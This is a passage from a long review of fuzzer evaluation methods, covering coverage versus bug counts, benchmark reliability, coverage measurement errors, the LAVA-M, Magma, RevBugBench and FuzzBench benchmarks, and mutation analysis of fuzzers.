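| B | 4,900 / 2 | 5,200 / 5 | 5,500 / 7 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4,800 / 1 | 5,100 / 4 | 5,400 / 6 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4,700 / 0 | 5,000 / 1 | 5,300 / 2 | 4 | 4 |

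In every row, branches and bugs rise together, so the correlation is 1 for each fuzzer. But the two final rankings differ. With n fuzzers, and d standing for the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks, the agreement is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Here the differences are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the sum of their squares is 6 and the agreement is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Someone who chose the fuzzer with the best coverage would get the third-best bug finder.

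The correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a fuzzer's total coverage and total number of bugs can't go down during a run, so they will almost inevitably rise together. The number of inputs tried would also rise with the number of bugs. The agreement of 0.50 is the relevant figure for choosing between fuzzers.

Rankings also treat tiny and large differences alike, so Böhme and colleagues compared the fuzzers in pairs as well. For each pair they calculated how often coverage and bugs favored different fuzzers, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level expected from chance and 1 for complete agreement. The averages depend on which differences had to be statistically significant:

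| Required significance | Programs on which the two measures disagree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage and bugs, p ≤ 0.05 | 11% | 0.53 |
| Coverage and bugs, p ≤ 0.0001 | 4% | 0.87 |
| Coverage only, p ≤ 0.05 | 23% | 0.37 |
| Coverage only, p ≤ 0.0001 | 18% | 0.39 |

The last two rows apply to a researcher who measures only coverage. Even when the difference in coverage has a tiny p-value, there is nearly a one in five chance, on a typical program, that the fuzzer with lower coverage found more bugs. Some of that disagreement must be noise in the bug counts, because these rows include pairs whose difference in bugs was not significant.

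Longer runs did not make the two measures agree more, and running more than 20 trials had little benefit. Böhme and colleagues concluded that researchers should report both coverage and bugs on at least ten programs.

### How reliable is a ranking by bugs?

The 2022 study measured how well rankings by coverage matched rankings by bugs, which it used as the standard. Four years later, Madadi and colleagues, including Böhme, argued that this comparison had overlooked how noisy the bug rankings were. They split the test programs randomly into halves and found that the bug rankings from the two halves agreed poorly.

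Their measure comes from psychology, where researchers use it to check whether a questionnaire measures one thing consistently. A questionnaire is reliable if people who score high on one half of the questions also score high on the other half. Here, fuzzers replace the people and programs replace the questions. The mean split-half reliability is the average agreement between the two halves, calculated with the formula above.

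Madadi and colleagues then added a comparison *between* the measures. They ranked the fuzzers by coverage on one half and by bugs on the other half, and again averaged the agreement. This shows how well coverage on some programs predicts the ranking by bugs on different programs. The study used nine fuzzers on FuzzBench and eight on Magma, the benchmark of known bugs:

| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
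|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs | Bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage | Bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, fuzzers' coverage on old programs predicts which of them will find the most bugs in new programs better than the number of bugs they found in the old ones. On Magma, the two measures predict this almost equally well.

Madadi and colleagues explain this by comparing coverage to the time a student spends studying and bugs to exam results. If the exam has only a few questions, the grade depends heavily on which topics come up. Study time may then predict the next grade better than the last grade does. FuzzBench is like a short exam because its bugs are sparse and some are triggered only by very specific inputs. Magma's developers put many known bugs into its programs, so a fuzzer's score there depends less on luck.

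Noise may explain much of the disagreement reported in 2022. Psychologists have long used a rule of thumb that noise limits the agreement between two measures to about the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For coverage and bugs, that limit is √(0.84 × 0.37) = 0.56 on FuzzBench and √(0.78 × 0.60) = 0.68 on Magma. The observed values, 0.63 on FuzzBench and 0.61 on Magma, are close to these limits. The FuzzBench value is above its limit, which shows how rough the calculation is with so few fuzzers. Still, it suggests that coverage and bugs would rank *these* fuzzers in much the same order if there were enough programs to average out the noise.

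A related formula estimates that if a set of programs has reliability r, a set k times as large has a reliability of about kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Each half of FuzzBench had eight programs, with a reliability of 0.37 for bugs and 0.84 for coverage. Raising 0.37 to 0.84 requires a k of about 9, so a ranking by bugs would need around 70 programs of this kind to be as stable as a ranking by coverage on eight.

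### Should researchers still prefer bugs?

Klees and colleagues advise treating bugs as the main measure and coverage as secondary. This makes sense when there are many bugs and someone can identify them reliably. The newer results show that it can lead to the wrong choice of fuzzer when there are only a handful of programs and few bugs. If fuzzer A finds six bugs and fuzzer B finds four, but B covers more code on most programs, B may well be the better choice for a new program. Madadi and colleagues consider coverage a reliable basis for benchmarking.

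These results support using coverage to compare fuzzers like the ones tested. Most of those belong to the AFL family, and nearly all use coverage to guide their search. Among such fuzzers, high coverage may simply reflect good engineering, such as speed and useful mutations, which also helps find bugs. Coverage could be a poor guide to bug finding for a fuzzer that works differently. For example, a directed fuzzer is designed to ignore most of the program, so it may find its target bug with very little coverage. A developer could also add a technique that reaches more code but tests it less thoroughly. The study covers only programs written in C and C++, and mostly bugs that cause crashes.

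The average also has exceptions. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) compares measures on FFmpeg and HarfBuzz, a text-layout library. Most fuzzers' coverage leveled off early and stayed similar, and fuzzers with higher coverage did not always find bugs more efficiently. The paper also warns against raw bug counts, which vary a lot and depend on how many bugs a program contains.

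So benchmarks should still report both coverage and bugs found, as Böhme and colleagues recommended in 2022, but the reason has changed. In a benchmark with few bugs, coverage is better evidence of how fuzzers will rank elsewhere. A clear lead in bugs found across many programs should count for more than a lead in coverage, since the purpose of a fuzzer is to find bugs. And how well rankings carry over to other programs matters less to someone who wants to fuzz one particular program.

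### Errors in measuring coverage

All of this assumes researchers measure coverage correctly, but 45% of the papers Schloegel and colleagues reviewed do not clearly explain how they measured it.

Some researchers report the number of "paths" AFL finds, which sounds like coverage but is roughly the number of inputs the fuzzer saved as interesting. Many of these inputs may run nearly the same code. EcoFuzz (2020) changes how AFL chooses inputs from its queue, and its developers reported that it found more paths with fewer inputs. When Schloegel and colleagues measured branch coverage on three programs, EcoFuzz did worse than both AFL and AFLFast, except on libpng, where it was about level with AFLFast. EcoFuzz's developers replied that they had followed common practice at the time and had designed it to find paths, not branches. Böhme and colleagues advise against using paths to compare fuzzers.

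Coverage comparisons can also depend on which build of the program is used to measure them, as FishFuzz's evaluation shows. Testers build extra checks for memory errors into a program, and these checks contain branches of their own. FishFuzz tracked coverage of those branches and saved inputs that reached new ones, while its rivals did not track them and discarded such inputs. FishFuzz's developers then measured every fuzzer's coverage with FishFuzz's own build of the program. On cxxfilt, this method showed the AFL++-based version of FishFuzz covering 8.44% more edges than AFL++ itself. When Schloegel and colleagues measured the same runs with a standard AFL build, the difference was 1.69%.

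FuzzBench avoids this bias by replaying every fuzzer's saved inputs on a separate build that uses LLVM's standard coverage tools. But in a registered report on these measurements, Holl and colleagues found possible errors at every stage.

In one case, FuzzBench counted a branch in the database program SQLite as covered, although it may never have run. The coverage data showed that the branch had run about 18 quintillion times. To save time, LLVM does not count every branch directly, but calculates how often a condition was false by subtracting the number of times it was true from the number of times the program checked it. Two threads had updated the same counter at once and lost an increment, so the result was −1, which the computer stored as an enormous positive number.

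The order of inputs can also affect measured coverage. HarfBuzz's test setup makes some memory allocations fail pseudorandomly to test the library's error handling. Whether an input reaches the error-handling code therefore depends on the inputs before it, but FuzzBench does not replay inputs in their original order. When Holl and colleagues restarted the program for each input, the same files produced noticeably different coverage.

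One of their corrections erases LibAFL's 1.4% lead over AFL++ on HarfBuzz. In C++, programmers can write a function once as a template, from which the compiler generates several versions for different types of data. FuzzBench uses the highest branch count from any one version instead of adding up the branches covered in all of them. This gives LibAFL a median of 11,073 branches and AFL++ 10,920. Adding up all versions gives AFL++ 21,044 and LibAFL 21,042.5, a meaningless difference.

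These are preliminary results from ten trials on 3 of FuzzBench's 23 programs, and Holl and colleagues have not yet established how many published rankings would change. They still consider FuzzBench the right tool because its measurements are independent of the fuzzers. But an error of this kind could create or erase a reported coverage gain of 1 or 2%, like DARWIN's over AFL or FishFuzz's corrected lead.

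Bugs can also inflate coverage directly. A fuzzer that tests firmware, the software built into devices, may trigger a bug that overwrites the address where the program should continue. The program then jumps to code it could not normally reach, and that code counts toward the fuzzer's coverage. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes such a case and notes that the developers of Hoedur, another firmware fuzzer, had to patch 12 of their 37 test programs to prevent this.

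Even a correct coverage total doesn't show which code a fuzzer reached. The *SBFT'25 Competition Report* (2025) notes that two fuzzers can cover the same number of edges but have almost none in common. In Holl and colleagues' tests on Bloaty, honggfuzz covered about 10% fewer branches than AFL++, but over ten trials it reached 112 branches that AFL++ never did. A ranking by total coverage would put honggfuzz last of the four fuzzers tested, but someone who already runs AFL++ might gain by adding it.

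## What do benchmarks with known bugs settle?

Counting bugs takes so much work mainly because nobody knows in advance which bugs a program contains. In a benchmark with known bugs, software can identify which bug a fuzzer has found, and researchers can see which ones it missed. But known bugs are hard to collect. *LAVA*, by Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, mentions an earlier collection of 14 carefully documented real bugs that took about six months to assemble. Researchers have since tried inventing bugs, reintroducing old ones, and removing safety checks from working code.

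### LAVA-M and its magic values

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues presented LAVA in 2016 as a way to insert thousands of bugs automatically. It works in four steps:

1. Run the program on a normal input and track where each byte of that input goes.
2. Look for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, so that changing them does not alter its behavior.
3. Find a later point in the same run where the program reads or writes memory.
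4. Add code there that sends this access out of bounds if the unused bytes equal one particular number.

In the LAVA paper's example, a program copies data to an address d. LAVA changes the address to d + (b == 0x6c617661) × b, where b is four unused bytes of the input. The comparison equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the address stays d unless b is exactly 0x6c617661, a "magic value" whose bytes spell "lava". A fuzzer that guesses at random has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching it on each attempt. At 1,000 attempts per second, it would need 50 days on average, even if it changed only those four bytes.

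LAVA-M is a set of four small Unix programs with 2,265 injected bugs, 2,136 of them in one called who. In the first test, a well-known fuzzer found 16 bugs and a tool that analyzes a program's code found 27, with only two in common. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues took the small overlap as a sign that the bugs were not easier for one strategy to find.

LAVA-M's bugs favored fuzzers that can work out magic values, the specific values a program checks for in its input. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) ran seven fuzzers on LAVA-M, ten times each for 24 hours. On the program `who`, AFL++ triggered 819 bugs and honggfuzz 750, while AFL and the other four triggered one each. Anyone who saw only these results would have expected a huge difference between AFL and AFL++, but the two performed about equally on most programs in *Magma*, the same researchers' benchmark of real bugs.

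The LAVA paper recommends using several kinds of trigger in a full evaluation, but LAVA-M uses only one because the others interfered with each other when one program contained many bugs.

Dolan-Gavitt, one of LAVA-M's creators, later showed in *Of Bugs and Baselines* (2018) that ordinary AFL needs only simple changes to do well on the benchmark. With a dictionary, a list of values to paste into inputs, AFL finds almost all the planted bugs in three of the four programs. On `who`, it found 1,731 bugs in 24 hours with a dictionary and two other simple changes. One was to split each comparison into smaller steps, which lets the fuzzer guess one byte at a time, as in the "HI!" example. Dolan-Gavitt also found that the original seed for `md5sum` made the program process 20 files on every run. With one small file instead, AFL ran more than ten times as fast. New fuzzers that beat AFL's published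 LAVA-M results had therefore beaten a much weaker baseline than AFL with these changes.

### Angora's gradient descent

Angora (2018) was one of the fuzzers that did extremely well on LAVA-M. Its main new idea was to treat each condition in a program as a mathematical function and use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that brings the function closer to the desired value. To satisfy x = 1,000, for example, it can measure whether a change to the input brings x closer to 1,000.

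*When Results Are All That Matters* (Zeller, Just and Greshake, 2019) describes how a student who wanted to improve Angora looked into why it worked so well on LAVA-M. When he replaced gradient descent with random search, Angora did about as well. In nearly every case, the first input it tried already satisfied the condition, because another part of Angora had extracted the magic value and copied it into the right place. Random search did worse only when it had to start from a random value.

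Angora's developers had tested gradient descent separately, but Zeller and colleagues identify two problems with that test. First, all the methods started from inputs that AFL had generated. AFL had already satisfied most conditions that random changes can satisfy, so the remaining conditions were ones that random search is bad at. Second, the version with gradient descent also used magic-value extraction, so it could hardly do worse than its closest competitor, random search with the same extraction.

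Angora's developers agreed that a fuzzer that can copy the magic value solves the condition immediately, but said gradient descent has advantages on other kinds of conditions. Zeller and colleagues still consider gradient descent promising and do not dispute that Angora finds the bugs in LAVA-M. They could not get the version of Angora used in the original experiments, so the published code may behave differently. Still, LAVA-M could not show whether Angora's main idea works, because almost none of the benchmark's bugs required gradient descent.

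### Putting old bugs into new programs

Hazimeh and colleagues built Magma from real bugs in real programs. An old version of a program usually contains only one or two known bugs, so Magma takes the current version and puts many of the program's past bugs back in. The first release had 118 bugs in seven widely used programs, including the image library libpng, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database SQLite.

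To add a bug, someone reads the bug report, finds the change that fixed the bug, and undoes that change in the current code. They then work out exactly when the bug does damage and insert a check just before the faulty line. Each time the program gets there, the check records that the fuzzer has *reached* the bug. If the line divides c by a × b, for example, and a or b is zero, the check also records that the fuzzer has *triggered* the bug.

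Magma calculates the check's condition without branching so that the check doesn't help the fuzzer. An ordinary "if" statement would create a new branch, and a coverage-guided fuzzer would save any input that took it.

Hazimeh and colleagues distinguish a third stage, in which the fuzzer *detects* the bug, usually because the program crashes or a memory checker reports an error. One OpenSSL bug shows why the first two stages need separate records. Every fuzzer reached it within about 10 seconds, but some took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it. A coverage measure would have counted that line as fully covered after 10 seconds. One libpng bug is hard to detect because its only symptom is that two ways of getting the size of an image's color table can give different answers. Fuzzers triggered it within seconds, but nothing crashes, so no standard memory checker would report it.

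An audit of an AI model has similar stages. The auditing agent may raise the right topic, the target model may then show the unwanted behavior, and the agent may recognize it.

The accuracy of Magma's records depends on the conditions that people write for it. The division example comes from the Magma paper, and its condition is incomplete. The numbers are 32 bits long, so if a and b are both 65,536, their product is too large to store and wraps around to zero. The program would crash, but the check would not record a trigger. The example is an illustration, not one of the 118 bugs, but it shows how easy it is to miss a case.

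### What to do with bugs that a fuzzer never finds

Magma compares fuzzers partly by how long they take to trigger each bug, but many trials end before that happens. Suppose fuzzers A and B each run for five 24-hour trials. A triggers a bug in three trials, after 2, 5 and 9 hours, and B triggers it in only one, after 1 hour. If we average only the successful trials, B looks better, at 1 hour against 5.3.

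Survival analysis includes the failed trials. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Hazimeh and colleagues use, calculates the probability that a bug is still undiscovered at a given time. Whenever a trial triggers the bug, we multiply the current probability by the share of the remaining trials that did not trigger it at that moment. For fuzzer A:

| Time | Trials still searching | Probability that the bug is still undiscovered |
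|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 5 hours | 4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 9 hours | 3 | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 |
| 24 hours | 2 | 0.40 |

The area under this curve is the mean survival time within the 24-hour limit. It is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.40 = 12.8 hours for A and 19.4 hours for B, so A is now clearly ahead.

When all trials have the same time limit, this gives the same result as counting each unsuccessful trial as 24 hours. The method is more useful when some trials stop early. If a computer failure had ended one of A's unsuccessful trials after 6 hours, only two trials would still have been searching at 9 hours, and the probability would have fallen to 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30. The calculation includes the six hours the interrupted trial ran, without guessing what would have happened next.

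Fuzzers with the same mean survival time can still differ in important ways. A fuzzer that always needs 20 hours to find a bug has the same mean as one that finds it immediately in one trial out of six and otherwise fails. The full survival curve distinguishes the two.

### Which fuzzers did best on Magma?

Hazimeh and colleagues tested AFL, five fuzzers based on it (AFLFast, AFL++, FairFuzz, MOpt and SymCC-AFL) and honggfuzz. They ran ten trials of 24 hours and ten of seven days for each fuzzer and program, which took 200,000 hours of processor time.

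In the 24-hour trials, honggfuzz and MOpt each did significantly better than all the other fuzzers on three of the seven programs, and honggfuzz was also best on libpng. AFL, AFLFast, AFL++ and SymCC-AFL had different average bug counts, but most of the differences were not significant. With ten trials each, a non-significant result rules out only large differences.

Honggfuzz may have won partly because it ran at least three times as many inputs per second as the AFL-based fuzzers. It also tracks partial progress on comparisons, so it can build up a required piece of text step by step. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

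MOpt overtook honggfuzz in the seven-day trials. It triggered 11 more bugs after the first day, none of which honggfuzz ever triggered. Klees and colleagues found the same time-limit problem with AFL and AFLFast, but here it appears with real bugs and on a scale of days.

In the 24-hour trials, the fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43, and no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. Every fuzzer consistently found the same 17 easy bugs, so those bugs don't help rank the fuzzers by number of bugs found. But a fuzzer that misses one probably has something wrong with it.

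A newer version of Magma produced a different order. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports 24-hour experiments in which AFL++ triggered 40 bugs, honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. AFL++ may have improved more than honggfuzz since 2020, but the programs, bugs and fuzzer settings may all have affected the result. The paper gives neither the number of trials nor a statistical test, so it is stronger evidence that the updated benchmark works than that AFL++ is now better than honggfuzz.

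### How far can one trust a list of old bugs?

Some of Magma's 118 bugs may be impossible to trigger, because later changes elsewhere in the program may have blocked them. When Hazimeh and colleagues published Magma, they had triggering inputs for only about 45% of the bugs. Bugs that can't be triggered don't affect a ranking by number of bugs found, since no fuzzer can find them, but they make it hard to say how much a fuzzer missed. The best fuzzer in the 24-hour trials found 31% of all the bugs, or 68% of those known to be triggerable.

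The bugs with a known triggering input are not a random sample either. Where no such input was public, Hazimeh and colleagues ran fuzzers to produce one. They concede that this could favor bugs fuzzers can find, but don't see this as a problem because anyone who triggers another bug can add it. That helps only if someone has a tool that finds the missing kind of bug. The original bug reports have a similar bias. If AFL or libFuzzer found many of these bugs, the benchmark favors tools that search the same way, but today's users want to find the bugs those tools missed.

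One bug can also cause or hide another. Hazimeh and colleagues describe a program that copies text into a 16-byte buffer and then divides by the text's length, which is stored right after the buffer. A text that is too long overwrites the stored length. If the new value is zero, the program divides by zero even though the text was not empty. If the overflow replaces a zero with something else, a real division by zero disappears. Since nothing after the first triggered bug is reliable, Magma stops recording at that point. This avoids false credit, but if every input that reaches a deep bug triggers a shallow one first, no fuzzer can get credit for the deep bug. In practice, a developer would fix the first bug and run the fuzzer again.

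Using known bugs also doesn't change the fact that different fuzzers do well on different programs. On Magma, Madadi and colleagues found only moderate agreement between bug-based rankings of fuzzers from two halves of the benchmark.

### Keeping the bugs alive

When a benchmark puts old bugs into current programs, the work has to be redone as the programs change. The second main version of Magma, released in 2021, had 138 bugs in nine programs. When its maintainers updated the programs in 2025, 57 of those bugs no longer fitted the new code. They adapted most of the 57 and retired 11, which left 127 bugs in the benchmark. They had also found 246 newer entries for the same programs in the public vulnerability catalogue, but the total suggests they added none, so Magma's current bugs seem to date from 2021 or earlier.

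Riom, Houy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks*, studied how long such bugs last. They took 32 Magma bugs for which they could find a public input that triggers the bug, undid each fix in newer versions of the program, and ran the input again:

| Version of the program | Bugs that the original input still triggered |
|---|---|
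| Close to Magma's original version | 24 of 32 |
| Latest version, after undoing only the fix | 17 of 32 |
| Latest version, after undoing other changes as well | 26 of 32 |

The extra nine bugs in the last row took a great deal of manual work, and the whole project lasted more than a year. Stricter input checks caused about half of the failures. A different input may still trigger a bug that such a check blocks, so these counts are minimums.

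The more changes someone undoes to restore old bugs, the less the program resembles the current version that Magma was supposed to provide. After Riom and colleagues restored one bug in the programming language Lua, most of Lua's tests failed. They also found two Lua bugs that cannot be in the same program because the changes needed to restore them conflict. They suggest revising the benchmark every year and dropping bugs that have become too hard to maintain, which would require a steady supply of new ones.

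Magma's maintainers list at least 45 papers from 2021 to 2025 that use it, with 14 in each of the last two years. Its popularity makes results easier to compare, but also gives developers more reason to tune their fuzzers to its bugs.

### Removing safety checks automatically

Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022), in *FixReverter*, try to combine LAVA's automation with more realistic bugs. They read the fixes for 814 known vulnerabilities and found that 170 of them followed one of three patterns:

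- The fix stops early if something is wrong, for instance by leaving a function when an address is missing.
- It adds another condition to an existing test.
- It corrects a bad value, for instance by reducing a length that exceeds the maximum.

FixReverter searches a program for code that looks like one of these fixes and removes it. The code may not have been a fix originally, since many programmers include such checks from the start. In ten programs, FixReverter found 28,005 matching places. It kept only those where an automatic analysis indicated that the unprotected value could reach a memory access, then dropped another 102 because removing the code made the program crash on its seed inputs. The remaining 7,910 bugs form the RevBugBench benchmark.

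Because the ten programs contain so many bugs, a single input may trigger several before the program crashes. FixReverter therefore reruns the input with only one of those bugs present at a time, then with pairs, and so on. A bug that crashes the program alone is an individual cause, and a pair that crashes it only when both bugs are present is a combination cause.

Zhang, Patterson and colleagues ran five fuzzers on each program three times for 24 hours. Together the fuzzers reached 24% of the bugs, triggered 8%, and produced crashes with 219 individual causes, fewer than 3% of the bugs. The median numbers of individual causes per program add up to 146 for AFL++, 139 for Eclipser, 120 for AFL, 115 for libFuzzer and 108 for FairFuzz. Three trials are too few to show a significant difference on any one program, but the spread in these totals is at least plausible, unlike the 819 to 1 between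 AFL++ and AFL on LAVA-M's largest program. Of the 219 causes, 91 were found by all five fuzzers and 42 by only one, so the benchmark contains both easy and hard bugs.

FixReverter's main advantage over Magma is that it makes new bugs easier to create. Researchers can apply it to other programs or give each evaluation a different sample of bugs, which makes it harder to tune a fuzzer to the benchmark. But developers could still tune a fuzzer to the three patterns, which cover only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities studied. The first pattern accounts for 170 of the 219 individual causes.

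It is also unclear how many of the other 7,691 bugs can cause a crash on their own, so RevBugBench is even less useful than Magma for estimating the share of bugs that a fuzzer misses. And no real program lacks hundreds of its safety checks at once. The fuzzers found slightly more combination causes (221) than individual ones, and a developer who had forgotten only one check would never encounter a combination cause. However, AFL++ came first whether or not combination causes were counted.

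### FuzzBench

Running trials costs money, whatever bugs a benchmark contains. In March 2020, *FuzzBench* (Metzman, Arya and Szekeres, 2020) announced a free, automated service from Google for evaluating fuzzers. A researcher supplied instructions for building a fuzzer, and the service ran it and its rivals in the same environment, normally with 20 trials of about 23 hours on each program. Every 15 minutes, the service collected the inputs that each fuzzer had saved, to measure their coverage over time.

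FuzzBench is mainly a coverage benchmark. Google later added programs with bugs to find, but the service distinguishes bugs by their call stacks, which is about as unreliable as stack hashing. Many of its programs have no known bugs. Zhang, Patterson and colleagues built RevBugBench into FuzzBench partly to provide a more reliable bug count.

For each program, a FuzzBench report compares every pair of fuzzers with a U test. It then summarizes each fuzzer's results across programs by its average rank and its average coverage score, where the best fuzzer on each program scores 100. The two measures can disagree because only the score depends on how large the differences in coverage are. For example, AFL's very low coverage on libpcap would give it a score of about 2 there but might lower its rank by only one place.

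The report also tests whether average ranks differ by more than chance. It starts with the Friedman test, which checks whether the fuzzers differ at all across the programs. A second test, named after Peter Nemenyi, gives the critical difference, which is the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant. For k fuzzers and N programs it is

q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where q comes from a table and allows for the number of pairs compared. For 11 fuzzers at the 5% level, q is about 3.22. With 23 programs, the critical difference is 3.22 × √(132/138), or about 3.1 places. In the 2022 FuzzBench experiment of that size, most fuzzers were within about two places of each other, so the test could not tell them apart, even though the report still listed them in order.

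The number of trials does not appear in this formula because the test treats the programs as the sample. FuzzBench would need about 100 programs to reduce the critical difference to 1.5 places.

Comparing a handful of fuzzers this way takes tens of thousands of hours of processor time, so the free service let more researchers afford a good experiment. It also ran all the fuzzers under the same conditions, so researchers had fewer chances to favor their own by accident. Google kept the data, which let others reuse it in later studies.

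Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues (2021) thought FuzzBench was on its way to becoming a standard platform. That has only partly happened. Few of the 2023 papers that Schloegel and colleagues sampled used it, and by 2025 Zhang, Malmain and colleagues could no longer get coverage reports from the service.

Researchers were still using FuzzBench in 2026, when Madadi and colleagues and Holl and colleagues both based studies on it. Its code is open source, so researchers can run and repair it themselves. But they have to pay for the processor time, and readers have to trust them to have set up the rival fuzzers properly.

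## Can deliberately broken copies of a program replace known bugs?

Old bugs are scarce and take work to maintain, and LAVA-M's injected bugs all depended on the same kind of trigger. Mutation analysis offers a much larger supply. It makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and counts how many of these faults a set of tests catches. Software engineers have long used it to grade hand-written tests. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, were apparently the first to compare fuzzers this way. ("Mutation" here means a change to the program, not the changes a fuzzer makes to its inputs.)

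### One small fault per copy

The following fragment copies a message into a buffer that holds 64 bytes:

```
unsigned int len = read_length(msg);
if (len <= 64)
    copy(buffer, msg, len);
return len;
```

A mutation operator is a rule for introducing a fault, such as "reverse a comparison" or "change a number". Software applies each rule wherever it fits, and every application produces one faulty copy, called a mutant. Four mutants of this fragment behave very differently:

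| Change | Effect | What a test would see |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `unsigned` | A length of −1 passes the check, and `copy` then treats it as an enormous number | A crash, but only if a message declares such a length |
| `<=` becomes `>` | The program copies only messages that do not fit | Normal messages disappear silently, and very long ones probably cause a crash |
| `64` becomes `80` | The program writes up to 16 bytes past the end of the buffer | Perhaps nothing, even for a message of 70 bytes |
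| `return len` becomes `return 0` | The program reports the wrong length | A wrong answer, but usually no crash |

A test kills a mutant if the mutant's behavior on that test is detectably different from the original program's. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number generated. A fuzzer that kills 120 of 200 mutants has a score of 60%.

Many real bugs involve more than one wrong symbol, so the method depends on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that real programs are nearly correct, and a few small edits would fix most faults. The coupling effect is that tests that catch simple faults will very probably also catch complex ones. For example, a 70-byte message that exposes the wrong limit in the third mutant would also expose a program with no length check.

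### Mutants that no test can kill

Changing `len <= 64` to `len < 65` also produces a mutant, but for whole numbers the two conditions mean the same thing. Researchers call this an equivalent mutant. Another example is a program that no longer checks whether it has already stored an answer, so it recalculates the answer every time, which is slower but gives the same result.

Equivalent mutants make the score hard to interpret because nobody knows how many there are. If 40 of the 200 mutants are equivalent, the fuzzer above killed 75% of the mutants it could have killed; if 80 are equivalent, it killed 100% of them. Görz and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 10–23% of mutants are equivalent.

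Equivalent mutants matter less when comparing fuzzers, since no fuzzer can kill them. A fuzzer that kills 120 mutants remains ahead of one that kills 100. But the score doesn't show how many of the surviving mutants could be killed.

### How to fuzz 141,278 mutants

A hand-written test suite may run in seconds, so running it on thousands of mutants is practical, but a fuzzer may need a day for each. Görz and colleagues generated 141,278 mutants for seven test subjects, using 31 mutation operators. Some operators imitate ordinary programming errors, and others imitate known kinds of vulnerability, for instance by making a program reserve too little memory. One day-long trial on each mutant would take 387 years of processor time per fuzzer.

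A common shortcut is to generate the tests once, then run each test only on mutants whose faulty line it reaches. But a fuzzer responds to the program it is testing, so it may generate different inputs for a mutant than for the original. Görz and colleagues therefore split the work into two phases:

1. Each fuzzer runs on the original program for 48 hours, 13 times. The researchers take the median run by coverage and try its saved inputs on the mutants. This quickly kills all the mutants that the fuzzer can catch just by exploring the program.
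2. The fuzzer then has one hour to attack each surviving mutant, starting from the saved inputs. This gives it a chance to notice the fault and aim at it.

In the second phase, they also pool mutants that are unlikely to affect each other. If no saved input runs both fault A and fault B, they put both faults in one copy of the program, called a supermutant. They randomly group faults that no input has reached, 100 at a time. If the fuzzer finds no crash in a supermutant, all the faults in it count as undetected.

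If the fuzzer finds a crash, they check which of the faults the crashing input ran. If it ran only A, then A counts as killed and fuzzing continues on the rest. If it ran both A and B, the two were not independent as assumed, so they split the supermutant and rerun the same input on the separate parts to see which crash. The fuzzer then starts again on the faults that haven't been killed.

Pooling reduced 141,278 mutants to 37,146 runs, a factor of 3.8. That factor ranged from 1.8 for guetzli, an image encoder, to 20 for libevent, a networking library. The split into phases saved roughly another factor of 25. Each fuzzer took about four years of processor time, and all four fuzzers together took just under a month on four large servers.

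Pooling could hide a fault if one mutation prevents another from causing a crash. To check this, and whether one hour of fuzzing was enough, the researchers fuzzed 690 surviving mutants individually for 24 hours with every fuzzer. The fuzzers detected only three of them.

They also guarded against false crash reports, because a fuzzer that reported a crash on every input would otherwise be credited with killing every mutant. They reran the input from each reported crash on clean builds of the original and the mutant, and counted the crash only if the original exited normally and the mutant exited differently.

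### What the fuzzers killed

Adding up the results for all seven subjects gives the following totals:

| Fuzzer | Faulty lines run | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 43,694 (30.9%) | 12,378 (8.8%) |
| Honggfuzz | 42,930 (30.4%) | 12,287 (8.7%) |
| AFL | 34,819 (24.6%) | 11,823 (8.4%) |
| libFuzzer | 36,589 (25.9%) | 10,637 (7.5%) |
| At least one of the four | 44,816 (31.7%) | 13,053 (9.2%) |

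AFL++ and Honggfuzz differ by only 91 killed mutants, which could easily be chance, because the comparison uses one median run per program from the first phase and one hour per supermutant in the second. The large number of mutants adds less precision than it seems to, because one input that reaches a new function may kill hundreds of them at once. Three of the seven subjects account for 88% of AFL++'s kills. AFL's coverage of guetzli also varied widely between first-phase runs, from 2,500 to 12,000 faulty lines.

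The low percentages also depend on the test setup, so they don't measure how good the fuzzers are. Two of the subjects test the same library, c-ares, which looks up internet addresses, and have the same 4,822 mutants. AFL++ killed 20 mutants with the setup that only creates queries and 315 with the one that reads replies, mostly because the first runs very little of the library.

The inputs that the fuzzers saved in the first phase, while exploring the original program, killed 97.5% of all the mutants that any of the fuzzers killed. This is to be expected, because none of the four fuzzers tries to target likely faults. A fuzzer that does might gain more from the second phase, although Görz and colleagues note that their method could put such a fuzzer at a disadvantage if it gains little from the first.

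For ranking these four fuzzers, counting killed mutants added almost nothing to measuring coverage. Without re2, a library for matching text patterns, both measures rank AFL++ first, followed by Honggfuzz, AFL and libFuzzer. The table includes re2, and there AFL ran fewer faulty lines than libFuzzer but killed more mutants. AFL kept crashing on re2's mutants, which distorted its coverage of that library.

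### Running a faulty line is not detecting the fault

The fuzzers ran the faulty line in 44,816 mutants but killed only 29% of them. Görz and colleagues examined 100 of the survivors by hand. Eleven were equivalent, meaning they behaved the same as the original program, and five might have led to a crash. The other 84 changed the program's behavior but probably couldn't crash it, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes would probably miss them no matter how many inputs it tried.

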